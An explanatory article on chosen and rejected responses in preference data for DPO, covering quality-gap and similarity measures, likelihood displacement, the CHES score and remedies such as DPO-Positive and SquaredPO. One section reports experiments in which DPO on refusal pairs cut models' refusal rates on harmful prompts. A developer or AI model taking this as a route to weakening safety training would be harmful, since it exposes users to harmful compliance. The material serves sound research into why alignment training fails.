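# Quality gap and similarity between chosen and rejected responses in preference data

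## Preference pairs, and how their quality gap and similarity are measured

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents, then learns to answer requests by imitating good answers. In a later stage, it often learns from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which is marked as better. The marked response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Comparisons are attractive partly because people can often say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason that training on comparisons spread.

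In an invented example, the prompt is "How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in a day?" The chosen response is "A healthy adult can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours." The rejected response is the same sentence with the 4 changed to a 9, a dangerous overdose. It could instead have been a paragraph about headaches and the weather. Anyone producing such pairs has to choose between near misses and obvious failures, and the research disagrees about which teaches a model more. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cite two studies in which a wider gap in quality helped and two in which a moderate gap did best.

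Either people or models can write the responses, and either can label them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, give examples of most combinations. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, people ranked responses that models had written. The Stanford Human Preferences data pair up comments from Reddit, so the writers are presumably human too. In many newer datasets, models both write and label the responses. Other datasets pair human responses with model responses. In the dataset behind *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the chosen response in 91% of 5,386 pairs and models supplied the rejected ones, so a model trained on these pairs may pick up the experts' style along with their judgment. Labelers often disagree. Shen and colleagues quote human agreement of 76% on summaries and 73% on general instructions,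 and note earlier work in which agreement fell as the two responses came closer in quality.

### What training does with a pair

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses. For each prompt x and good response y, it lowers the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y. This loss has no term for bad responses.

To use a comparison, a developer needs a way to turn "better" into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the chance that the chosen response (w, for winner) beats the rejected one (l, for loser) depends only on the difference:

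P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_w − r_l), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

A reward model is a network that learns such scores from labelled pairs. Developers often take the SFT model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to minimise −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l), which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, because adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt would change no prediction. A score of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better.

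The older recipe had a second step, in which reinforcement learning raised the model's average reward while a penalty held it close to a frozen copy of its starting state, the reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and their method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, is the one that most work on pair quality uses. The derivation is short. The model that best satisfies the old objective has a known form:

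π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Estimating Z(x) is expensive, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference that Bradley–Terry needs. What remains is the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and the DPO loss simply puts it where the reward model's score used to be:

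loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Before the first update, the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. Suppose β is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards now differ by 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, which raises the predicted preference to only 53.5%. A difference of 1 would require the ratio of the two probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. In responses of hundreds of words, small changes in the probability of each word can produce that growth because they multiply. Each update pushes to raise the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, with a weight of sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). Pairs that the model still orders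 wrongly get the most weight. During training, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the probabilities may move in opposite directions, both rise or both fall while that difference grows.

The DPO loss has no term for how much better the chosen response is. It uses only the label of which response won, so it treats a pair that a judge rated 10 and 2 the same way as a pair rated 8 and 7.5. Some later variants add a margin, but in plain DPO the size of the quality gap can matter only through the texts themselves, the reliability of the label, or the decision to keep or discard the pair.

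### Where the responses come from

Responses are on-policy when they come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure for each in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In the on-policy version, the model answers the prompt twice and a judge, often another language model, picks the winner. In the off-policy version, two other models answer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent on-policy example. The developers drew four responses per prompt from their own SFT model, had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score them, and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points, and neither response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. The 2-point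 minimum controls the quality gap, and the length limit is a crude control on similarity.

A large share of the experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset that is off-policy for nearly every model now trained on it. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and, for each, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B. To make the four responses dissimilar, they mixed model families and sizes and gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. It also wrote a separate critique of each response with an overall rating. Researchers then pick one of the four responses as chosen and another as rejected.

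D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback, so the winning response in a pair may be worse than what Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have written itself. Several groups therefore keep UltraFeedback's prompts and replace the responses. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used versions in which the model being trained had answered each prompt five times and a reward model had picked the best and worst answers.

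Researchers commonly measure success with AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. The raw win rate strongly favors longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the same GPT-4 Turbo model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detail instead of brevity. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero to get the length-controlled win rate. With this correction, the same two requests gave 41.9% and 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to that of Chatbot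 Arena, where people vote (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94). Win rates from different papers are rarely comparable because base models differ and some groups use a different judge, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy rejected responses, which are sampled from the model being trained, into UltraFeedback data. At a 10% share, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

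### Two axes on one prompt

A quality gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. Similarity is how alike the two are in wording, content or internal representation. Neither determines the other, as the paracetamol prompt shows. Each cell below contains a second response to compare with "A healthy adult can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours."

| | Alike | Unlike |
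|---|---|---|
| **No quality gap** | A paraphrase: "A healthy adult can take at most 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours." | Another good answer: "The limit is eight 500 mg tablets, spread over the day at least four hours apart." |
| **Large quality gap** | One wrong digit: "A healthy adult can take up to 9 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours." | An off-topic ramble: "Headaches come and go with the weather, and many people find that a walk by the sea does wonders." |

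Strictly, the top row holds no preference at all. A dataset that demands a winner will get one anyway, by taste or by chance.

Responses with similar ratings can be nearly identical or share almost no wording. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show some of the UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest rating gaps. In one pair, both responses fill a blank with the word "INFUSE" and differ only in "into" versus "to"; both are rated 8. In another, the prompt is a greeting. The chosen response explains at some length that an AI has no feelings, while the rejected one says it is doing well and asks after the user. Both are rated 7, though they share almost no wording. Pairs with the largest gaps are rated 10 and 2. In one of these, the prompt asks how many chloroplasts a hyena has, and one response explains that animals have none while the other answers about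 100.

Small rating gaps are common in UltraFeedback. Pang and colleagues describe about half of its pairs as having a gap under one point, but their counts suggest that "one point or less" is safer wording. Of some 61,000 pairs, 18,653 have a gap under 1.0 and 30,653, or half, have a gap under 1.5, and the ratings they print move in half-point steps. Filtering out pairs with small gaps would therefore remove much of the data.

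### Measuring the quality gap

The easiest measure to compute is the difference between the two responses' ratings, which a dataset like UltraFeedback already contains. It is coarse, and it reflects the judge's quirks. Averaging over several aspects can also make a lethal error look like a small gap in quality. If the 9-gram answer scored 5 on three of UltraFeedback's aspects and 1 on truthfulness, its average would be 4, only one point below a perfect response, though a judge might well mark it down for helpfulness too.

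A reward model gives a finer scale. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the gap as the absolute difference between the two responses' rewards, |r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)|. However, a reward model can score the worse response much higher. In one pair they show, the incorrect answer scores 6.2 points above the correct one, which under Bradley–Terry implies a 99.8% probability that the incorrect answer is better. Good reward models also disagree with each other. Deng and colleagues took pairs that one strong reward model had selected for the widest possible gap and rescored them with a second model that performs similarly on a public benchmark. Many of the pairs were ambiguous according to the second model's scores.

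Even an accurate measure of the quality gap leaves out how good the responses are, since two excellent responses can be as far apart as two poor ones. Pan and colleagues tested the effects of the gap and of chosen-response quality separately, scoring responses with a large reward model. When two datasets had nearly the same average gap (about 3.5), the one with better chosen responses led to a length-controlled win rate of 33.0%, compared with 24.3% for the other. When they instead kept the chosen responses identical and cut the gap from 3.54 to 1.92, the win rate fell by only 1.4 points. So if an experiment widens the gap by using better chosen responses, any improvement may come mostly from those responses rather than from the wider gap.

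The third measure replaces the reward model with the language model's own implicit reward, |β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))|. People file it with the other two because it looks the same on paper, but it answers a different question. It records how far the model has already learned to tell the two responses apart, and it changes as training goes on. For a model that has not yet begun DPO it is zero on every pair, which is why Deng and colleagues first train a small model on a random sample of the data and read the gaps off that. (A related habit is to treat a model's validation loss on a pair as the pair's difficulty.)

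On UltraFeedback, they found that implicit gaps correlate only weakly with the gaps from an external reward model. Pairs with a high implicit gap had external gaps across almost the whole scale, including strongly negative values, where the reward model preferred the rejected response. Implicit gaps from models of one and three billion parameters agreed closely with each other. In the pair with the 6.2-point error, the language model's implicit reward correctly favored the other response by 5.5. The two measures also lead to opposite advice about which pairs to select. Earlier work had found gains from selecting pairs with large reward-model gaps and also from selecting pairs with small implicit gaps. Huang and colleagues give an example with large gaps on both measures, which the first rule would select and the second would reject.

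### Measuring similarity

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It is 1 for the pair with 4 and 9 grams and 5 for the harmless paraphrase, which changes "up to" to "at most", so the overdose is closer to the correct answer by this measure.

Jaccard overlap divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in either. Researchers usually count tokens, the word fragments that models process, but this example uses whole words. The sentence with 4 grams and the one with 9 grams each have 14 distinct words. They share 13 and together contain 15, so their overlap is 13/15, or 0.87. The paraphrase shares 12 words out of 16, which gives 0.75. The answer about eight tablets shares only "hours", out of 28 words, which gives 0.04, and the ramble shares only "a", out of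 30, which gives 0.03. By this measure, a good answer and a useless one are almost equally far from the reference. Jaccard overlap also ignores word order and repetition, so two sentences with the same words but opposite meanings can score 1.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for whole datasets. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four sets of preference pairs from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and computed the average of each measure for every set.

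| How the pair came about | Jaccard overlap of tokens (%) | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model lightly revises the trained model's answer | 43.11 | 1108 |
| Two answers from the trained model, ranked by a judge | 39.06 | 1258 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18.05 | 1203 |
| Trained model's answer against a stronger model's own answer | 24.35 | 1607 |

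The on-policy pairs in the second row are more than twice as similar as the off-policy pairs in the third by Jaccard overlap, but slightly less similar by edit distance. Response length probably explains the disagreement, because two short answers with nothing in common can need fewer edits than two long ones with scattered differences. Dividing the edit distance by length would remove much of this effect. Even the lightly revised pairs differ by far more than one digit, averaging over a thousand characters.

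Embedding distance is meant to compare more than wording. A separate network converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Shen and colleagues found far more highly similar pairs in HH-RLHF, where models of one family wrote both responses, than in UltraFeedback, which deliberately draws on a mixed pool of models. This measure can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. It tends to miss small factual differences, because a response with one wrong digit is still about the same drug, in the same style, and so has nearly the same embedding. The measure also depends on the choice of embedding model, although Shen and colleagues tried several and found them highly correlated. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) instead computes its similarity score, CHES, from the hidden states of the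 model being trained.

Pang and colleagues found a negative correlation between rating gap and embedding distance in UltraFeedback, so responses further apart in rating tended to be closer in embedding. If similarity were a stand-in for the quality gap, the correlation would be positive. They call the result counter-intuitive and suspect the embedding model. They may be right, and the result comes from one embedding model on one dataset. But it is puzzling only if we assume that the quality gap and embedding distance should rise together, and nothing in the paracetamol table supports that assumption.

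The assumption that similar responses are also close in quality is still widespread, and the vocabulary encourages it. *REAL* (2024) defines a "hard" pair as the one whose embeddings are closest together. Pang and colleagues define a "difficult" pair as one with a small rating gap, yet they explain the harm such pairs do to training by the subtle differences between similar responses. "Contrastive" is even more confusing, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use it for pairs that differ in as few respects as possible, while Pan and colleagues use "contrastiveness" for a wide preference gap. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) brings the confusion into the data with a grading prompt that asks a model to rate the "clarity" of a pair of mathematical solutions. High clarity means that the rejected solution is obviously flawed, and low clarity means that it is deceptive and resembles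 the chosen one. The scale has no obvious place for a deceptive solution that looks nothing like the correct one.

Whether a rejected response should be a near miss or an obvious failure cannot have one answer until we specify whether "near" means close in quality or close in wording. The 9-gram answer is close to the chosen response in wording but very far from it in quality. An experimenter who sorts pairs by a sound measure of quality will group it with the ramble about headaches, while one who sorts by edit distance will group it with the harmless paraphrase. The first may report that hard pairs hurt and the second that they help, and both may be right about their own data.

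## Why very similar pairs can push the chosen response down

The DPO loss has no term for similarity or for the quality gap, but similarity still affects training because it determines how much changing the probability of one response also changes the probability of the other. When two responses are alike in certain ways, lowering the probability of the rejected response can lower the chosen one's by more than training directly raises it. The chosen response then becomes less likely even as its lead over the rejected response grows. Noam Razin and colleagues named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* in October 2024, after several groups had noticed chosen responses becoming less likely during DPO.

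### What one update does to both responses

Write u for the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the DPO loss is −log sigmoid(u). The slope of this function is −sigmoid(−u). The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities contribute nothing to the gradient, and the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = −β · sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen) · (g_w − g_l)

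Here g_w is the gradient of log π(y_w|x), the direction of parameter change that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and g_l is the same gradient for the rejected response. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which means along g_w − g_l, and the sigmoid affects only the length of the step.

For a small step, each log-probability changes in proportion to the overlap between its own gradient and the direction of the step:

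change in log π(y_w|x) ∝ |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

change in log π(y_l|x) ∝ g_w · g_l − |g_l|²

change in the lead ∝ |g_w − g_l|²

The last quantity is a square, so a small enough step never narrows the lead. But the chosen response loses probability whenever g_w · g_l is larger than |g_w|². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. The rejected response then loses probability faster than the chosen one, so the loss still improves. Gradients tend to be short for text that the model already predicts confidently, since its probability has little room to rise. The chosen response is therefore more likely to lose probability when it is already probable and the rejected response is similar but less probable.

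Switching to a close relative of DPO doesn't remove the problem. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that IPO, a variant that trains towards a fixed lead, also depends on the trained model only through the difference between the two log-ratios. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, losses of this family cannot improve a model on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. This is a separate weakness of training on differences, since the theorem concerns the model that minimises the loss and does not involve similarity.

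### A worked case with three words

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It also has a list of numbers, called a token vector, for each token it can produce. Multiplying the hidden state by a token's vector gives that token a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. Suppose each list contains a single number, the model can answer only No, Never or Yes, and a fixed offset for each word produces the starting probabilities below. Training then uses No as the chosen response and Never as the rejected one, and changes only the hidden state.

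| | Token vector | Probability at the start | Rate of change of log-probability | Probability after the hidden state has moved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 80% | −0.2 | 28% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 10% | −1.2 | 1.3% |
| Yes | +2 | 10% | +2.8 | 71% |

The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to the hidden state is its token vector minus the probability-weighted average token vector. The average here is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.8, so the gradient is −0.2 for No, −1.2 for Never and +2.8 for Yes. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state by −0.2 − (−1.2) = +1, multiplied by the step size, and each log-probability changes by its gradient times that movement. No is now 22 times as likely as Never, up from 8 times, as the training intended, but the model's answer has switched to Yes.

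No and Never lie on the same side of zero, so what separates them is not "negative rather than positive" but "less negative", and Yes lies furthest in that direction. A less similar pair has the opposite effect. If the same model learned to prefer No to Yes, the hidden state would move by −3 and the log-probability of No would rise at a rate of 0.6. (Never would rise faster still, at 3.6.)

The example leaves out the changes that real training also makes to the token vectors. These changes always push the probability of a one-token chosen response up. Razin and colleagues prove that this probability cannot fall if only the token vectors change. In the example, the extra push would be 0.3 times the square of the hidden state, enough to reverse the initial fall of No if that square were above two thirds. So whether displacement occurs depends on the model's internal numbers as well as on the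 pair.

### Single-word experiments on real models

The same thing happens in real models. For *Unintentional Unalignment*, researchers showed a model a statement and asked it to answer in one word whether it would say such a thing. After a short round of SFT on such answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one random prompt with one pair of words. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any point, to rule out unstable training as an explanation.

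When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03. (This is the largest fall between any two steps, averaged over runs.) The fall was harmless because nearly all the lost probability went to lowercase "yes", with or without a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens from "Yes". The researchers call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse.

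Their main example of a catastrophic case is training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer No to Never. The probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and after five steps Yes had gained 0.40 on average. The shift to Yes did not last, and by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure to Yes, words such as No and Never also gained early on, but each in only one of the five runs they kept. The swing towards the opposite meaning therefore happened mostly in the first few steps. It is still a concern because developers often go through a preference dataset only once, so each pair contributes to just one update.

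Earlier work attributed the fall to models that were too small, training on many pairs, or the SFT stage before DPO, but it can happen without any of these. The runs above used a single pair and models of up to eight billion parameters. The fall also appeared without SFT, and the probability of Yes dropped from 0.94 to 0.10 in the base version of Llama-3-8B. More pairs can still make the fall worse because hidden states for different prompts usually overlap, so an update on one prompt also shifts the answers to others, even if their preferences do not contradict each other.

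### A similarity score based on hidden states

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. They call it CHES, for centered hidden embedding similarity:

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

H_w is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term is large when both sums are long and point in the same direction. The second term subtracts the squared length of H_w. The formula has the same form as the condition for displacement above, with hidden states in place of gradients, but it is an approximation. In the exact expression, each inner product of two hidden states has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. The researchers set all the coefficients to one because, on average, more than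 69% of them were positive.

Suppose H_w has length 10 and H_l has length 12. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, CHES is 108 − 100 = 8, and the pair is risky. If the cosine is 0.5, CHES is 60 − 100 = −40. Two identical responses score exactly zero, and a positive score is possible only if H_l is longer than H_w. CHES therefore depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them, so it isn't a measure of similarity in the everyday sense. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so extra tokens usually make a sum longer. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. A length-normalised version of CHES replaces both sums with averages.

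To test the score, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a model on each group separately with DPO and recorded how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed. In every model they tried, ranking the groups by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses in the highest group became much less likely, while those in the lowest group became more likely. Results on AlpacaFarm, a second preference dataset, were similar.

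Two other measures of similarity, length-normalised edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states, failed the same test. When the researchers grouped pairs by either measure, chosen responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few falls were small. A developer who filters by wording alone could therefore discard harmless pairs and keep the damaging ones. It is harder to say how much of CHES's success comes from length, because this test used the unnormalised version of CHES and did not include a ranking by length difference alone.

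### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from safety training. The experiment used 85% of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, for training. The model being trained answered each prompt twice, and a judge labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the chosen response.

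Whenever a pair contained one refusal and one answer that complied, the label thus favored the refusal. Yet after one pass of DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another, as in the No and Never example, and probability moved to answers that complied.

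Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again.

Five percent of about 370 training pairs is fewer than 20. At the stated batch size of 32, that gives one update per pass, compared with about twelve for the full set. Less training may explain why the filtered data did no damage, but it cannot explain why refusals increased. The researchers had also chosen the largest learning rate at which the loss still went down, which probably made the failure more severe than a lower rate would have.

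The experiment doesn't separate similarity from the quality gap. Two refusals of the same request are alike, but they are also about equally good, and picking the winner at random gave similar results. The responses in mixed pairs are both less alike and further apart in quality. The evidence for similarity as the cause is the mathematical analysis, which contains no term for quality, and the CHES rankings. By that reasoning, the sentences with 4 and 9 grams of paracetamol could also cause displacement, despite the large gap in quality between them. The harm could also be greater, because a question with one correct number has few harmless alternatives that could gain the probability the correct answer loses. A harmful request has many acceptable refusals, so some probability can shift among them without harm. Razin and colleagues make the same point about math tasks, where other groups had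 seen DPO lower benchmark scores.

### The earlier account, from pairs that differ by a small edit

In *Smaug*, published in February 2024, Arka Pal and colleagues found in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance could lower the probability of the chosen response.

The paracetamol pair shows how this can happen. Everything before the digit is identical, so its contribution to the two log-probabilities cancels. At the digit, training favors 4 over 9, as intended. The words after the digit are the same in both responses, but they follow different digits, and training can make them less likely. Suppose the model gives "grams" a probability of 0.6 after the 4 and 0.5 after the 9, from nearly the same hidden state. The chosen response pushes the score of "grams" up in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the rejected response pushes it down in proportion to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The net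 push is down because the model was already more confident of the word in the chosen response. Every later word can lose a little probability this way, and if a long passage follows the edit, the losses may add up to more than the digit's gain.

Razin and colleagues found that edit distance does not predict displacement in UltraFeedback, but this is compatible with the result for small edits. Two models that answer a prompt independently rarely produce texts that differ by one word, so even the closest pairs in UltraFeedback mostly aren't near-copies. Edit distance may help predict displacement when it is tiny but be of little use when it runs to hundreds of characters.

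Pal and colleagues' remedy was a new loss, DPO-Positive. Write Δ_w for log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) and Δ_l for the same quantity for the rejected response. Then

loss = −log sigmoid( β · [ Δ_w − Δ_l − λ · max(0, −Δ_w) ] )

The last term is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once its probability drops below that level, Δ_w counts 1 + λ times instead of once, so lowering both responses together is no longer an easy way to reduce the loss. The developer has to choose λ, and at the starting probabilities of the three-word example, the penalty would reverse the direction in which the hidden state moves only if λ were above 5.

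### Changing the loss, or changing the data

A simpler remedy adds an SFT term, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. This adds λ|g_w|², which is never negative, to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes. It works least well where it is most needed, because displacement requires g_w to be short relative to g_l. In the three-word example with β at 0.1, λ must exceed 0.25 to stop No from falling. Above that, the hidden state moves the other way, and Never gains on No. With only one dimension, the model cannot both raise No and prefer it to Never, but a real model has thousands of dimensions and can often do both.

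In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering by CHES raised the refusal rate further, even though the researchers had tuned the SFT term's strength for the best result on the training prompts. A dataset that paired refusals with harmful answers, built from human-labelled answers by many models, also caused no displacement. This suggests that improving the data works better than adding an SFT term when a developer can discard pairs or collect new ones, although the evidence comes from two small models and a few hundred prompts. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering by CHES improves a general assistant.

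Filtering by a measure that takes less compute did not work as well. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set aside the UltraFeedback pairs whose two log-probabilities under the reference model differed by 3 or less. They call these pairs noisy, though the labels may be correct. The difference in log-probability doesn't measure how similar two responses are in quality or wording, because unrelated texts can be equally probable. Removing these pairs before DPO made little difference to length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as the middle column shows.

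| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without the set-aside pairs | The same, then ComPO on 100 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

The last column shows the result of ComPO, the paper's method for learning from the set-aside pairs without a preference loss. ComPO makes many small random changes to the model's output layer, typically 1,600 or 1,800 per update. For each change, it checks whether the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It then combines the changes into one step, favoring those that passed both tests, and skips the update if too few did. A change that makes both responses less likely counts as a failure, although DPO might have rewarded it.

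However, Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard, another benchmark scored by a judge, fell from 14.4 with ordinary DPO to 10.5, a drop that Chen and colleagues attribute partly to shorter answers. Their direct evidence on displacement is also limited. They followed single pairs in two models, and in one of the clearer cases the chosen response's log-probability rose only from −46.761 to −46.728. The filter contributed little. When they applied ComPO to a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct already trained with DPO on all the pairs, it scored 27.03, compared with 27.14 with the filter.

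Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty meant to keep the model near its reference. In the objective from which DPO is derived, this penalty covers every possible response, but they prove that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. Under this narrower penalty, the best model gives each response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset is at least as good.

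The 37% comes from the function that defines DPO's penalty, t log t, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. The function is smallest at t = 1/e. Pipano and colleagues replace it with (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1, where the model equals its reference. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

loss = −log sigmoid( β · log(t_w)/t_w − β · log(t_l)/t_l )

SquaredPO divides each of DPO's log-ratios by the ratio itself, so a probability counts for more as it falls. At the paper's β of 0.01, the two log-ratios in DPO must differ by 100 before the quantity inside the sigmoid reaches 1. In SquaredPO, it reaches 1 once the rejected response falls to about 3% of its original probability, even if the chosen one doesn't change. The pressure on a pair can therefore weaken long before either probability collapses. But the new loss still depends on a difference, and the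 proof shows only that the condition on the minimum is necessary, not sufficient.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model. After one pass through the data, DPO won 51.8% of comparisons and SquaredPO won 50.8%. After four passes, DPO won only 34.7%, while SquaredPO won 51.0%. SquaredPO still lowered the probability of chosen responses, but much less than DPO did. Neither loss improved the summaries much, and the two scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass (29.6 for DPO, 29.2 for SquaredPO), so SquaredPO's advantage here is that it does little damage in long training.

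Two other approaches, discussed later, are Anchored Preference Optimization, which specifies whether each response should become more or less likely, and MixDPO, which uses an SFT loss for the pairs it classifies as difficult.

### How the failure shows in training logs

The curves that people check first still look good during displacement. In the three-word example with β at 0.1, moving the hidden state by 1 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.644 and raises the chosen response's lead in implicit reward from 0 to 0.10. But the chosen response's implicit reward falls from 0 to about −0.10, which means the response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Developers therefore need to plot the chosen and rejected rewards separately as well as their difference.

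How much a fall matters depends on the response's length, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. With β at 0.1, a chosen reward of −2 means that the log-probability has fallen by 20. Spread over 400 tokens, that makes each one about 5% less likely, but in a one-line answer each token would become far less likely. An average can also hide a minority of pairs with very large falls, so Pipano and colleagues plot the whole distribution. They also found that 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass of DPO kept losing it in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

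When the chosen reward falls, the model may have shifted probability to an equally good phrasing, as with the lower-case "yes", or it may have begun to comply with harmful requests. The logs don't show which has happened, so developers have to sample answers from intermediate versions of the model and read or grade them. For a refusal dataset, that means counting refusals on prompts the model hasn't trained on.

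## Making a pair by minimal edits

When two people or models answer a prompt separately, their responses usually differ in many ways. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chosen answer that cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is also longer. A developer who wants to reward the citations can't specify that in the label, so training may reinforce the length instead. The developer can avoid much of this problem by taking one response, changing only the feature the label is meant to reflect, and pairing the two versions.

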